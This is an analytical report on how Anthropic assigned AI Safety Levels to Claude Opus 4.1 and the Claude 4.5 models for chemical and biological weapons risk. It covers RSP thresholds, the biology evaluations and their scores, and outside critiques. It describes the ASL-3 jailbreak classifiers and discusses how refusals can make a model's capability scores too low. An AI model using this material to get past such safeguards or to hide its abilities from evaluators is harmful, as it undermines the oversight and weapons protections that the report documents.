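# Chemical and biological weapons risk in Claude Opus 4.1 and the Claude 4.5 models: how Anthropic set their safety levels

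## The rules Anthropic applied: safety levels, weapons thresholds and the burden of proof

Before releasing a model, Anthropic judges how much it could help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. That judgment determines the model's AI Safety Level (ASL), which sets how strong its protections must be. Between August and November 2025, Anthropic chose levels for four models. It released Claude Opus 4.1 in August, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September and Claude Opus 4.5 in November under ASL-3. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and faster model, came out in October under the lighter ASL-2. None was released under ASL-4, which Anthropic had not yet written.

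The rules behind these choices come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), or RSP, which the company wrote for itself. The first version, from September 2023, publicly committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025 and applied to all four releases. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026. The company explains its reasoning about each model in a system card, a report it publishes with the model on capabilities, safety tests and the release decision.

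### Two thresholds for weapons

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, an AI Safety Level (ASL) describes the safeguards around a model. Until October 2024 Anthropic also used the term for the models themselves, and people still speak loosely of "an ASL-3 model". Each level has a deployment standard, which guards against misuse of the model, and a security standard, which guards against theft of its weights (the learned numbers needed to run a copy outside Anthropic's control). A model moves up a level when it reaches a capability threshold, an ability that Anthropic named in advance as too risky to leave under the existing protections. The policy specifies the safeguards that each threshold requires.

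A model reaches CBRN-3, the threshold for ASL-3, if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to create or obtain, and deploy, CBRN weapons. Anthropic's example of such a background is an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. Anthropic worried that such a model could greatly increase the number of people and groups able to do this sort of damage, and saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve by as much.

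The comparison, defined in an appendix to the policy, concerns an attacker who has funding, up to a year to spend and no specialist knowledge at the start. It measures how much further that attacker would get with full access to the model than with the online resources of 2023. Anthropic fixed the date to capture the total risk created by the current generation of models. If the baseline moved, each model would look like a small step beyond the last. Anthropic admits that the comparison is hard to make in practice.

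The appendix also words the threshold slightly differently from the main text, which could matter. The main text has "create/obtain and deploy", while the appendix has obtaining, producing "or" deploying. Read literally, the appendix's threshold is easier to reach, since help with a single stage would be enough. The system cards use the version with "and".

A model reaches the CBRN-4 threshold if it can "substantially uplift CBRN development capabilities of moderately resourced state programs", which already have expert teams. Uplift means how much better people do a task with the model than without it. The model might provide it by designing novel weapons, greatly speeding up existing processes, or dramatically lowering technical barriers. As a working definition, Anthropic asked whether the model could bring a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists close to the level of a world-class,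 state-backed bioweapons team. That definition covers only biology, though CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Anthropic had added CBRN-4 only in March 2025, and by November it was describing the threshold in different words.

Neither definition contains a number. The definitions depend mostly on the words "significantly" and "substantially", and Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that it is uncertain how to choose a specific threshold for CBRN-3. It keeps a list of capabilities that would prompt stronger protections, but treats the list as sensitive and shares it only with bodies such as government AI safety institutes. A reader outside the company can therefore judge Anthropic's argument about a model, but has no public threshold to measure the model against.

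### What ASL-3 adds to ASL-2

| | ASL-2 | ASL-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Aim against misuse | Make misuse less common | Withstand persistent attempts at misuse |
| Main measures | Training the model to refuse harmful requests; automated detection of misuse; a usage policy; channels for reporting flaws | The ASL-2 measures, plus classifiers that block weapons content in real time, further monitoring afterwards, and rapid repair of weaknesses |
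| Thieves the security should stop | Most opportunistic attackers | Most non-state attackers, such as criminal groups and corporate spies, and state hackers using broad, untargeted methods |

For users, the main difference between ASL-2 and ASL-3 is the classifiers. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes them as separate language models that monitor Claude's inputs and outputs and block information an attacker would need. ASL-2 relies much more on the model's own trained refusals, which people can defeat with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around safety training.

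Anthropic designed the ASL-3 measures around a non-expert attacker who needs dozens of answers over weeks or months. Such a person would want a universal jailbreak, a single method that works for most questions in the field, so the defences chiefly target these. Anthropic pays outsiders between $1,500 and $26,000 for reporting one. It also exempts some customers from the classifiers when their work legitimately requires it, after vetting them by hand. The company acknowledges that its protection is weaker against an attacker who needs only a little guidance. It thinks this case is less likely but is not sure.

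The ASL-3 security standard does not cover state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, or about ten non-state groups with state-level resources. Anthropic justifies this by saying that further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase such groups' ability to do harm. This matters for the later decisions because it makes ASL-3 security depend in part on the finding that the model is well short of CBRN-4. If that finding were wrong, the model's weights would be least protected from the groups with the most to gain by stealing them.

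Anthropic wrote that it expected CBRN-4 to require ASL-4 deployment and security standards, and that it planned to specify them later. The policy's only indication of what they involve is in its rules on AI research, where ASL-4 security means protection against theft by state-level adversaries. But Anthropic committed to describing the safeguards for any threshold before training or deploying a model that reaches it.

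### Who has to prove what

Anthropic does not need to show that a model is dangerous before it applies ASL-3. It needs to show that the model is safe enough to do without. For a full, or "comprehensive", assessment, the RSP sets four requirements:

1. **Threat models.** Anthropic must make a compelling case that it has identified the likeliest and most consequential routes to harm, and that no route it has left untested carries a substantial amount of the risk.
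2. **Evaluations.** Tests must give strong evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills, and Anthropic must check that a low score reflects the model's ability and not a fault in the test.
3. **Elicitation.** Researchers must try to get the best out of the model, with resources comparable to those of a realistic attacker. Because an attacker might use a jailbreak or steal the weights, they must test versions without safety training.
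4. **Forecasting.** Anthropic must estimate, informally, how far further training and better prompting could raise the scores before the next round of tests.

If the case succeeds, the model can stay under ASL-2. Otherwise, Anthropic treats the model as though it had crossed the threshold and applies ASL-3. In a footnote, the company says it expects a substantial period in which models are not demonstrably close to a threshold but it cannot rule the risk out to its own satisfaction.

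Outsiders can infer fairly little about what a model can do from an ASL-3 label, since Anthropic applies it both to dangerous models and to those it is merely uncertain about. ASL-2 is a stronger claim, because it means Anthropic believes it has positive evidence that the model lacks the ability. Haiku 4.5 was therefore the release that most needed defending at CBRN-3, since it had the lighter protections.

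The same burden of proof applies at the next threshold. When Anthropic moves a model to ASL-3, it must also carry out a follow-up assessment, by the same procedures, to show that the model is sufficiently far from CBRN-4. By the summer of 2025 Anthropic had already built its ASL-3 protections and could easily apply them to another model as a precaution. But if it had failed to show that a model was sufficiently far from CBRN-4, it would have needed protections that it had not built or even specified. The policy provides for interim measures only at ASL-3, so such a failure could have delayed the model's release.

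Version 2.2 gives no figure for "sufficiently far". Anthropic's first policy had called for a sixfold safety buffer, but the company dropped it in October 2024, saying the science of evaluation was too immature to determine precisely what buffer a model needs. The same revision replaced tests fixed in advance with the general duty to make a case. Anthropic argued that fixed tests may miss new risks or be stricter than the threshold warrants. This is reasonable, but it also means that no published score automatically requires the company to act.

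### When a full assessment is due

Anthropic does not have to run a comprehensive assessment for every release. It first checks whether the new model is "notably more capable" than the last one that was comprehensively assessed. Either of two conditions is enough. The first is a gain of four times or more in effective compute on automated tests in risk-relevant areas. A fourfold gain means that the new model does as well as the old one would have done if trained with four times the computing power. The second condition is that six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements in drawing out a model's abilities have accumulated. Anthropic measures this by calendar time because it has no better metric. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, may also order a comprehensive assessment at their discretion.

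A model that meets neither condition needs no further testing. Each new model is compared with the last one that was fully assessed, not the last one released, so a series of small updates cannot avoid testing indefinitely. The weak spot is fine-tuning, because Anthropic defines effective compute by the performance of the pretrained model and covers later improvements only through the six-month condition. A model that gained a great deal from fine-tuning within six months could in principle meet neither condition, and it would then be tested only at the officer's discretion. Anthropic says that how to measure effective compute is an open research question.

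The check affected how much testing models received in 2025. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Opus 4.1 and *System Card* (2025) for Sonnet 4.5 report that neither model met either condition. Anthropic still tested both, but only with automated tests. According to the *System Card* (2025) for Haiku 4.5, that model belonged to a smaller class, so Anthropic ran automated tests aimed at ruling out the need for ASL-3. Only Opus 4.5 received a comprehensive assessment. Its *System Card* (2025) gives the model's strong performance as the reason; nearly six months had also passed since the previous full assessment, in May.

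### Rule-out tests, rule-in tests and the final decision

Most of the tests are rule-out tests, which use a task that the dangerous ability requires. If the model cannot do the task, it cannot have the ability, and Anthropic has the evidence it needs to stay at the lower level. This inference holds only if the task really is a prerequisite and the model was doing its best. To guard against underperformance, Anthropic tests several snapshots (versions saved at different points in training), including "helpful-only" versions without safety training, whose scores are not lowered by refusals. It bases its assessment on the highest scores that any snapshot achieved.

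A rule-in test is harder than a rule-out test, and a high score is evidence that the model has crossed the threshold. Rule-in tests usually involve trials with human participants, which makes them slow and expensive. In its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic described both kinds of test and said it had given priority to ruling capabilities out.

From Sonnet 4.5 onwards, Anthropic clarified that a model scoring above the threshold on a rule-out test has not been shown to have the ability being tested; the test can just no longer rule that ability out. This logic is correct, since a model may answer every textbook question in virology and still be unable to guide a novice through months of laboratory work. But under the RSP's burden of proof, a high score still matters because it removes a piece of the evidence that Anthropic needs. As models improve, one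 rule-out test after another stops being useful, and the case for the lower safety level has to rest on the harder tests or on expert judgement.

The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive choose a model's safety level after weighing all the evidence, so even a high score on a rule-in test does not automatically determine it. Anthropic described the same process for Opus 4 and Opus 4.5. The Frontier Red Team, which runs the capability tests, writes a report, and a second internal group, the Alignment Stress Testing team, independently reviews and criticises it. The report and the review both go to the officer and the chief executive. Anthropic also consults outside experts on the results during this process.

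Before deployment, the two decision-makers must share their conclusion and the underlying report with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic also consults on changes to the policy. The RSP does not require either body to approve the decision, and it does not give an outside evaluator a veto. About once a year, a third party reviews whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right. Where the policy is unintentionally ambiguous, the officer or the chief executive decides what it means. The internal criticism may well be thorough, but the people who judge whether Anthropic has met its burden of proof all work for the company.

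### Where things stood in May 2025

Anthropic first used ASL-3 in May 2025, three months before it released Opus 4.1. It placed Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 and left Claude Sonnet 4, released at the same time, at ASL-2. Anthropic had not concluded that Opus 4 had crossed the CBRN-3 threshold, but it could not rule this out, so it called the step precautionary and provisional. It found the model still far from the next threshold. In a trial where participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, those with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic had judged that anything up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable, but it considered the result too close to that limit to rule out the need for ASL-3. The figure for Sonnet 4 was 1.70 times, and Anthropic judged that the model had not improved enough to need the higher level. *Activating AI Safety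 Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that the protections were ready because the company had begun work on them before any model required them. Anthropic later compared Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 with Opus 4, and Haiku 4.5 with Sonnet 4.

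## What was tested, what was not, and what counted as a worrying score

Anthropic's two thresholds cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but its own tests in 2025 covered only biology. For the other three, the company relied on outside partners and on safeguards around the model.

### Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons

Anthropic ran no chemical weapons tests of its own under the RSP. In the system card for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Anthropic said it prioritized biological risks, had "some mitigations" for chemical risks, and drew on analysis by the UK AI Security Institute and the US AI Safety Institute, two government bodies that test AI models. In the Sonnet 4.5 card, Anthropic again mentioned mitigations but no longer named the partners who assessed chemical risks. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic wrote only that it monitored for chemical risks.

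Anthropic's reason is that it concentrates on the biological risks with the largest consequences, such as pandemics. This is a sensible priority, because an infection can spread far beyond the people first exposed to it. But CBRN-3 concerns how much a model helps someone with a basic technical background, and a model might well help more with chemistry than with virology. Anthropic's own tests would not have revealed this. For a full assessment, the RSP requires a case that no untested route carries a substantial amount of the risk, but for chemical weapons Anthropic has published little beyond its decision to prioritize pandemics.

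For nuclear and radiological weapons, Anthropic has had a formal partnership since February 2024 with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. The NNSA evaluates Claude models, and the two organisations use its findings to develop safeguards. The agency gives Anthropic only high-level metrics and guidance, and Anthropic does not publish the results. Outsiders therefore cannot check them, though the secrecy is easy to defend. Anthropic used almost the same paragraph about the NNSA in the cards for Opus 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, without stating whether or when the agency had tested the model in question.

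The cards for Opus 4.1 and Haiku 4.5 have no passage on any of these weapons. In both, Anthropic described the ASL-3 concern as help with "biological weapons" only. Anthropic ran no new tests with government partners before releasing either model. For Opus 4.1, it pointed to the tests on Opus 4, and it skipped them for Haiku 4.5 because it did not consider that a frontier model. Haiku 4.5 was the only model Anthropic released under ASL-2 between August and November 2025, and the model's card contains no evidence about chemical or nuclear weapons.

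Anthropic has since closed part of this gap. In May 2026 it reported evaluations of Claude Opus 4.8 that covered chemical as well as biological weapons, and it later gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 protections against misuse in both fields.

### The biology tests and their pass marks

Making a biological weapon takes many steps that demand knowledge and skill and often go wrong. Testing a model on the whole sequence would be too complex, so Anthropic tests it on steps that are likely to delay an attacker. The tests in the table are automated and need no human participants, so Anthropic can repeat them quickly for each new model.

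| Test | Threshold | Built by | Worrying score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form virology, two tasks | CBRN-3 | SecureBio and Deloitte (task 1); Signature Science and Deloitte (task 2) | Below 50% rules the ability out; above 80% rules it in; a score in between calls for more evidence |
| Virology Capabilities Test | CBRN-3 | SecureBio | 22.1% (the expert average) or more |
| LAB-Bench, four parts | CBRN-3 | FutureHouse | Human level or better on all four parts |
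| DNA synthesis screening | CBRN-3 | SecureBio | For at least one pathogen, a complete and workable design that several screening methods miss |
| Creative biology | CBRN-4 | SecureBio | No fixed mark; a clear rise over earlier Claude models |
| Short-horizon computational biology, six tasks | CBRN-4 | Faculty.ai | An average above the task's "lower bound" |
| Bioinformatics (Opus 4.5 only) | CBRN-4 | Experts whom Anthropic does not name | 0.623 (the human expert score) or more |

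Anthropic treats these threshold scores as reference points. It tries to get the model's best performance by studying failed attempts and rewriting the prompts. The model can usually search for information when answering knowledge questions, and it has specialised biology software for the longer tasks.

### The tests for CBRN-3

In the two long-form virology tasks, the model works as an agent, using tools to carry out a long job in many steps. Each task concerns acquiring a different pathogen, with one part on designing genetic sequences and another on writing laboratory protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. The overall scores Anthropic published are very close to the product of the scores for the two parts. On the second task, for instance, Haiku 4.5 scored 0.87 for protocols, 0.19 for sequences and 0.17 overall. A model that is strong in only one part therefore gets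 a low overall score, which is appropriate because an attacker would need both.

Anthropic labels these scores "max of 5" and "pass@5". These terms normally mean that a model gets credit if any of five attempts succeeds. This scoring is cautious, because a real attacker might not know which attempt to trust.

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) consists of questions about fixing problems in complex virology experiments, often with images. Ho and Berg (2025), of the research institute Epoch AI, describe it in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* SecureBio, which specialises in biosecurity, wanted questions whose answers people could not find online. Many depend on tacit knowledge, practical know-how that specialists seldom write down. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, even with internet access.

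The format partly explains this low figure. Each question lists several statements, and an answer is correct only if it includes every true statement and no false ones. This is harder for models than open-ended questions. Some of the problems are so specialised that they approach the limits of expert consensus. Anthropic also uses this format, and developers share the test through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so it is one of the few tests on which outsiders can compare models from different companies.

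LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, is a public test of general skill in biology. Anthropic uses the parts on interpreting figures, understanding protocols, manipulating DNA sequences and planning molecular cloning (copying pieces of DNA), and does not let the model use search or biology software. The mark requires human level on all four parts, so one weak part keeps a model below it. By November 2025, Opus 4.5 exceeded human level on every part except interpreting figures. Trouble reading graphs in published papers probably wouldn't stop an attacker, so it is not very reassuring that no model had reached the mark.

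The DNA screening test concerns companies that make DNA to order and check each order for dangerous sequences. It measures whether a model can design an order that would both work and get past the checks, for any of ten pathogens. No Claude model up to Opus 4.5 did both at once, although each could do one or the other. Anthropic also defined a "close" result, in which a model gets past at least one check and meets most of the requirements for a workable design, but did not state in the cards whether any model had achieved it. In August 2025, Anthropic corrected the scores it had published in May for two of the test's criteria.

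Anthropic had also used 33 questions about biological weapons, written by Deloitte staff and marked by hand. A score counted as worrying if the model matched or beat experts on 27 of them. In May 2025 the company judged the marking unreliable. It published no results on these questions for any of the four later models, though the Opus 4.5 card still lists them among its tests.

### The tests for CBRN-4

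The creative biology questions are about unusual ways to engineer harmless organisms. They stand in for inventing new weapons, so SecureBio can test for this ability without writing down dangerous ideas. Anthropic expects that a model that scores badly could not help invent a weapon, but it does not know what score should cause alarm. SecureBio first guessed that human experts would score about 10%, and biologists with PhDs later scored 14% on some of the questions. By then, Claude models scored far higher, so a threshold at expert level would have been useless. Anthropic instead looked for a substantial rise over earlier Claude models.

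Anthropic acknowledges that a series of small increases can take a model past a dangerous threshold even if none of them looks large. The published scores fit this concern fairly well. They rose from 0.41 for Sonnet 3.7 to 0.52 for Opus 4.5, with Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 in between, and no single step was larger than the margins of error Anthropic gave for the earlier models (0.08 to 0.10). Anthropic calls the test a weak signal and does not treat it as strong evidence that ASL-4 is unnecessary.

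The score also depends heavily on how Anthropic calculates it. Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.48, but it would have scored 0.79 if Anthropic had taken its best answer to each question from 30 attempts. Anthropic prefers the average because an attacker could not tell which answers were right. This is a fair argument, but it seems to apply as well to the virology tasks, where Anthropic does count a model's best attempt. Anthropic therefore uses the best attempt in a test for CBRN-3, where a high score only supports protections it had already built, and the average in a test for CBRN-4, where a high score would have been much more awkward for the company.

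The computational biology tasks come from Faculty.ai, an AI company. The model analyses pathogens and works on their design using professional software and large databases. It can earn partial credit. Faculty.ai helped set two bounds for each task: a lower one, below which a model clearly cannot do the task, and an upper one, above which it is succeeding. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that all its models were clearly below the lower bound on four of the six tasks. For Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 it reported three such tasks. Anthropic has not published how many tasks a model may pass before the set stops counting as evidence against ASL-4.

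For Opus 4.5, Anthropic added a test of basic bioinformatics, the analysis of biological data with software. The model processes raw DNA or RNA sequencing data and answers questions about the results, using workflows from published papers. The test has no specific link to weapons, but Anthropic reasoned that a model that could not speed up experts at basic work was unlikely to transform a state programme. Human experts with relevant PhDs scored 0.623 on part of the test. Opus 4.5 scored higher, so the first result Anthropic reported from the test could not rule out that the model might transform such a programme. Anthropic considered the lead modest and called it an early signal.

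### Helpful-only models and the highest score

Anthropic uses helpful-only versions and several snapshots to find the best a model can do, but it did this differently from one card to the next:

- **Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.** Anthropic used helpful-only versions when it had them and mostly published the results of the finished model. On the first virology task the finished models did better than their helpful-only versions, so removing the safety training does not always raise a score.
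- **Opus 4.1.** In August 2025 Anthropic reported that the model had done slightly worse than Opus 4 on the second virology task. In the card for Sonnet 4.5, a month later, it explained that it had not used a helpful-only version for that test.
- **Sonnet 4.5.** Anthropic tested the final model and a helpful-only version made from it, and generally reported the higher score. The helpful-only version did better on DNA screening and computational biology.
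- **Haiku 4.5.** Anthropic tested several snapshots but published the results of only one, which had scored highest on most tests. Another snapshot may have done better on a particular test. The company found no statistically significant difference between the published results and those of the released model.
- **Opus 4.5.** Anthropic took the highest score on each test separately, from whichever snapshot achieved it.

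The method for Opus 4.5 is the most cautious because it best estimates what the model might do if misused. But the changes in method make the system cards harder to compare. The highest score from several snapshots will usually exceed a single snapshot's score by chance, so some of the apparent progress between models may come from how the scores were reported. The Opus 4.1 results show the opposite error, since refusals could make a model look weaker than it was.

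### What the scores could still rule out

By the time Anthropic released Opus 4.1, its models had passed most of the CBRN-3 thresholds. Opus 4 had scored above 80% on one virology task and between 50% and 80% on the other, and it had reached human level on three of the four parts of LAB-Bench. Sonnet 3.7, an older model under ASL-2, had beaten the experts on the VCT. The models had not yet reached the thresholds for the DNA screening test or the figure questions in LAB-Bench.

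Anthropic kept Sonnet 4 at ASL-2 even though it had also scored above 50% on both virology tasks. The virology tests alone could not have justified that decision. It depended much more on the trial with human participants and on expert red teaming, in which biosecurity specialists probed the model and reported on what help it could give in making a weapon.

Models had already passed so many of the CBRN-3 thresholds that the tests were mainly useful for comparing one model with another. If a new model scored about the same as an old one, Anthropic could argue that it needed the same protections. That argument is only as sound as the decision about the older model, and it requires fairly precise scores. The May card lists Sonnet 4's scores on the two virology tasks as 0.55 and 0.635, but the Haiku 4.5 card lists them as 0.60 and 0.58 and doesn't explain the change. Differences of about 0.05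 between models on these tasks are therefore hard to interpret.

High scores were also inconclusive. Sonnet 4.5 exceeded 80% on both virology tasks, which should count as evidence that it had the ability. But Anthropic wrote that it had not determined whether the model had crossed the CBRN-3 threshold, and described ASL-3 as a precaution. The RSP permits this, but it is hard to see what automated score would have led Anthropic to conclude that a model had definitely crossed the threshold.

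The computational biology tasks also had a problem with data leakage. Anthropic noticed in May 2025 that models could get very high scores on some of them by finding the answer in the scientific literature or remembering it from training. The tasks were supposed to show whether a model could analyse a new pathogen, for which there would be no answer to look up. Leakage raises scores, so a low score is still good evidence that a model lacks the ability, but Anthropic can attribute a high score to leakage when the ability might be real. It reported the problem again for Sonnet 4.5, and said both times that it expected to improve the test. In the card for Opus 4.5, it reported results on the six tasks without mentioning leakage.

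### Epoch AI's critique

Ho and Berg published their critique in June 2025, three weeks after Anthropic first applied ASL-3. They examined eight AI companies' tests and concluded that the tests did not give strong evidence that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon.

One limitation was that a high score on multiple-choice and similar tests may mean only that the test leaves out the difficulties of real work, although a low score is good evidence that a model adds little risk. Epoch AI considered the VCT much more informative than LAB-Bench. LAB-Bench's protocol questions, for example, ask the model to find errors deliberately inserted into a published protocol, but a real attacker could look up the correct version.

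Epoch also objected that outsiders could not tell what many of the other tests measured. Anthropic had said that a fivefold improvement in its trial of plans for acquiring a weapon would create significant additional risk. The control group scored 25%, so a fivefold improvement would mean 125%, and Anthropic had not stated whether scores could go above 100%. Publishing the range of the scale would reveal little that is dangerous, although some secrecy is necessary in this field, and Anthropic says it shares its complete assessment with its outside testing partners. Epoch added that companies may have an incentive to test too little or to understate what they find, because a worrying result brings extra safety work.

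The last objection was that the tests left out physical obstacles. People who doubt that AI greatly raises the risk often point out that the work requires a well-equipped laboratory and manual skill that scientists acquire only through practice. Written tests capture little of either. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025) made a related call for more precise accounts of how AI increases the risk and for realistic experiments with clear controls.

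Epoch answered some of the objections itself, noting that expert virologists do not seem to regard manual skill as much more important than the other obstacles, and that many people already have access to suitable laboratories. Anthropic had also published more than its competitors. It reported ten biological tests for Opus 4, compared with OpenAI's four for o3 and o4-mini, and was the only company to give specific risk thresholds. Epoch concluded that Anthropic had been largely justified in applying ASL-3, because the danger remained plausible after the tests and nobody could rule it out.

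Epoch, however, thought Anthropic was probably mistaken to call the VCT "saturated", because the best model at the time scored 43.8%, leaving plenty of room for improvement. They disagreed partly because they used the word differently. Anthropic meant that models had passed the expert average, so the test could no longer rule out the ability, while Epoch meant that scores could no longer rise. Both points are right, and Anthropic was more precise in the card for Sonnet 4.5, where it wrote that the test was no longer valid for ruling out the ability and served mostly for comparison.

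SecureBio has some evidence on the physical objection. According to the summary of a talk by one of its staff, *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, the team checked AI-written protocols in real laboratories and found that they worked. This makes it harder to dismiss the written tests as mere exam questions, but it does not show that a novice could carry out the protocols. Another defence is about cost. The blog post *Five Things (June 5, 2026)*, under the heading "Best evidence per buck", describes an argument that places such tests in a four-tier hierarchy of evidence, starting with reasoning from first principles. The tests are clearly better than reasoning alone, but that does not make them sufficient for a release decision.

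The missing physical obstacles matter less for Anthropic's decisions than the kinds of help that no test covers. A written test without those obstacles is easier than the real task. If a model fails it, the case for lighter protections becomes stronger, and if it passes, the worst result is that Anthropic protects the model more than it needed to. The obstacles also matter less at CBRN-4, because a state programme already has laboratories and trained staff. Untested kinds of help, however, could make a model look safer than it is. Help with chemical weapons is one example, and another might be months of troubleshooting for a beginner, which even the long virology tasks barely resemble.

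Anthropic admits that it does not know how the uplift it measures in a test translates into real-world uplift. Its best estimates come from a probabilistic model, and it reports that experts disagree about how much tacit knowledge matters. It has funded longer studies of laboratory skills to find out. Epoch suggested running such studies regularly, perhaps every six months, because they would be too expensive to repeat for every release. It also warned that a study that provides a working laboratory may exaggerate how much a model would help an attacker, while one that lasts only a few weeks may miss what a determined person could do in a year.

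## Claude Opus 4.1, August 2025: an update judged too small to need a full assessment

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025, less than eleven weeks after Opus 4. The company kept the new model under ASL-3 and concluded, without a full assessment, that ASL-4 was unnecessary. It argued that Opus 4.1 differed so little from Opus 4 that the conclusions it reached in May still held.

### Why the policy required no new tests

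Anthropic's policy requires a full assessment only when a model is "notably more capable" than the last one assessed in full, meaning that it has either a fourfold gain in effective compute or about six months of accumulated improvements. Anthropic stated that Opus 4.1 met neither condition relative to Opus 4. The models' release dates confirm this for the six-month condition, but outsiders can't check the compute condition because Anthropic published no estimate. The exemption from further testing seems to cover ASL-4 as well as ASL-3, since Anthropic uses the same procedures for both.

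Most public evidence suggests that the update was small. Anthropic's release announcement, *Claude Opus 4.1* (2025), presents the model as an upgrade to Opus 4 at the same price. In a software blog post published on the day of the release, also titled *Claude Opus 4.1*, Willison (2025) called the gains on Anthropic's own benchmarks very small. The score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, rose from 72.5% to 74.5%. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.1* page gives the model 145 on a general capability index, against 143 for an Anthropic model released on 22 May, which must be Opus 4 or Sonnet 4.

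One result in the announcement suggests a larger improvement. The coding company Windsurf reported a gain of one standard deviation on its own benchmark, about as large as the gain from Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4. Under its policy, Anthropic plans to measure effective compute in areas that include coding and science. A single customer's benchmark can't show a fourfold gain in effective compute. But Anthropic had given Sonnet 4 a full assessment, so it would have been useful to see the estimate that put Opus 4.1 below the threshold.

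### The tests Anthropic ran anyway

Anthropic tested the model voluntarily, to track its progress and check its own assumptions. Because Opus 4.1 would have ASL-3 protections in any case, the company focused on confirming that the model was well below the ASL-4 thresholds. It used only automated tests and gave low priority to those that models had already saturated. It ran no trials with human participants or expert red teaming, and arranged no new testing by government partners.

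| Test | Threshold | Opus 4 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative biology | CBRN-4 | 0.47 ± 0.09 | 0.48 ± 0.09 |
| Computational biology: tasks below the lower bound | CBRN-4 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Long-form virology, task 1 | CBRN-3 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Long-form virology, task 2 | CBRN-3 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| LAB-Bench: protocols | CBRN-3 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| LAB-Bench: DNA sequences | CBRN-3 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
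| LAB-Bench: cloning | CBRN-3 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| LAB-Bench: figures | CBRN-3 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

Apart from the second virology task, no score moved by more than 0.02. Anthropic saw minor improvements on two of the six computational biology tasks. On one, Opus 4.1 still scored below the lower bound. The other was apparently one of the two tasks on which earlier models had already done too well for the result to rule anything out. On one of those two tasks, half of the outputs from Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 had exceeded the lower bound in May.

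The DNA screening results also changed little. Opus 4.1 fully met two of the five criteria and did about as well as Opus 4 on the rest. It was still far from reliably meeting two of those, and Anthropic was also correcting its May scores for the same two. In May, Anthropic had noticed that its new models scored lower than Sonnet 3.7 on one of them. It attributed those scores, which turned out to be wrong, to differences in how the new models approached molecular biology, which it was still exploring.

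Results outside biology were also consistent with a small update. Opus 4.1 solved an average of 18.4 of 42 hard programming problems, up from 16.6 for Opus 4, and 18 of 35 security challenges, up from 16. It did slightly worse than Opus 4 on several AI research tasks.

### How refusals can look like weakness

The largest change in the table is the fall on the second virology task, from 0.72 to 0.67. In August Anthropic described this as "slightly poorer performance" at designing sequences. Multiplying the scores for the task's two parts shows where the model lost marks:

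- **Opus 4:** 0.91 for sequence design × 0.79 for laboratory protocols = 0.72
- **Opus 4.1:** 0.85 for sequence design × 0.79 for laboratory protocols = 0.67

The protocol scores were identical, so the entire drop came from sequence design. A reader in August would naturally have concluded that the update had made Claude a little worse at this skill.

A month later, in a chart caption in the Sonnet 4.5 card, Anthropic gave a different reason: it had not used a helpful-only model for that test. A model that refuses part of a task loses marks for work it might have been able to do. If Opus 4.1 was as good at sequence design as Opus 4 but lost one mark in fifteen by refusing, it would have scored 0.91 × 14/15, or about 0.85, the score Anthropic published.

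Other results make this explanation plausible. In separate tests of clearly harmful requests, Opus 4.1 gave harmless responses 98.76% of the time, compared with 97.27% for Opus 4, so it was slightly more inclined to refuse. The virology task had also provoked refusals before, and in May Anthropic had to use a helpful-only version of Sonnet 4 for part of it. The comparison was also uneven because Opus 4's 0.72 was the best result from several snapshots, while the version of Opus 4.1 tested might refuse to answer.

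Anthropic has not published a score for Opus 4.1 on this task with the refusals removed, so the size of the effect is unknown. The effect did not change the safety level, because the task tests for CBRN-3 and the model already had ASL-3 protections. Anthropic also did not break its policy, which requires testing without safety training only as part of a full assessment.

The same problem would matter more in the computational biology tasks, which involve work on pathogens and count towards the decision on ASL-4. Anthropic did not say in August whether it had used a helpful-only version of Opus 4.1 for these tasks. It did use one for Sonnet 4.5, and that version scored higher than the released model. Anthropic's September explanation covers only the second virology task, which suggests that the other tests were unaffected, but the company did not say so. If Opus 4.1 did refuse parts of the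 computational biology tasks, its scores, which were similar to Opus 4's, could understate its ability.

### Scores that change between system cards

Anthropic also gave slightly different scores for the same models in successive system cards:

| Score | May 2025 | August | September | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, virology task 1 | 0.83 | 0.84 | – | – |
| Opus 4, virology task 2 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.75 | – |
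| Opus 4, creative biology | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.45 | – |
| Opus 4.1, virology task 1 | – | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 (October) |
| Opus 4.1, creative biology | – | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.488 (November) |

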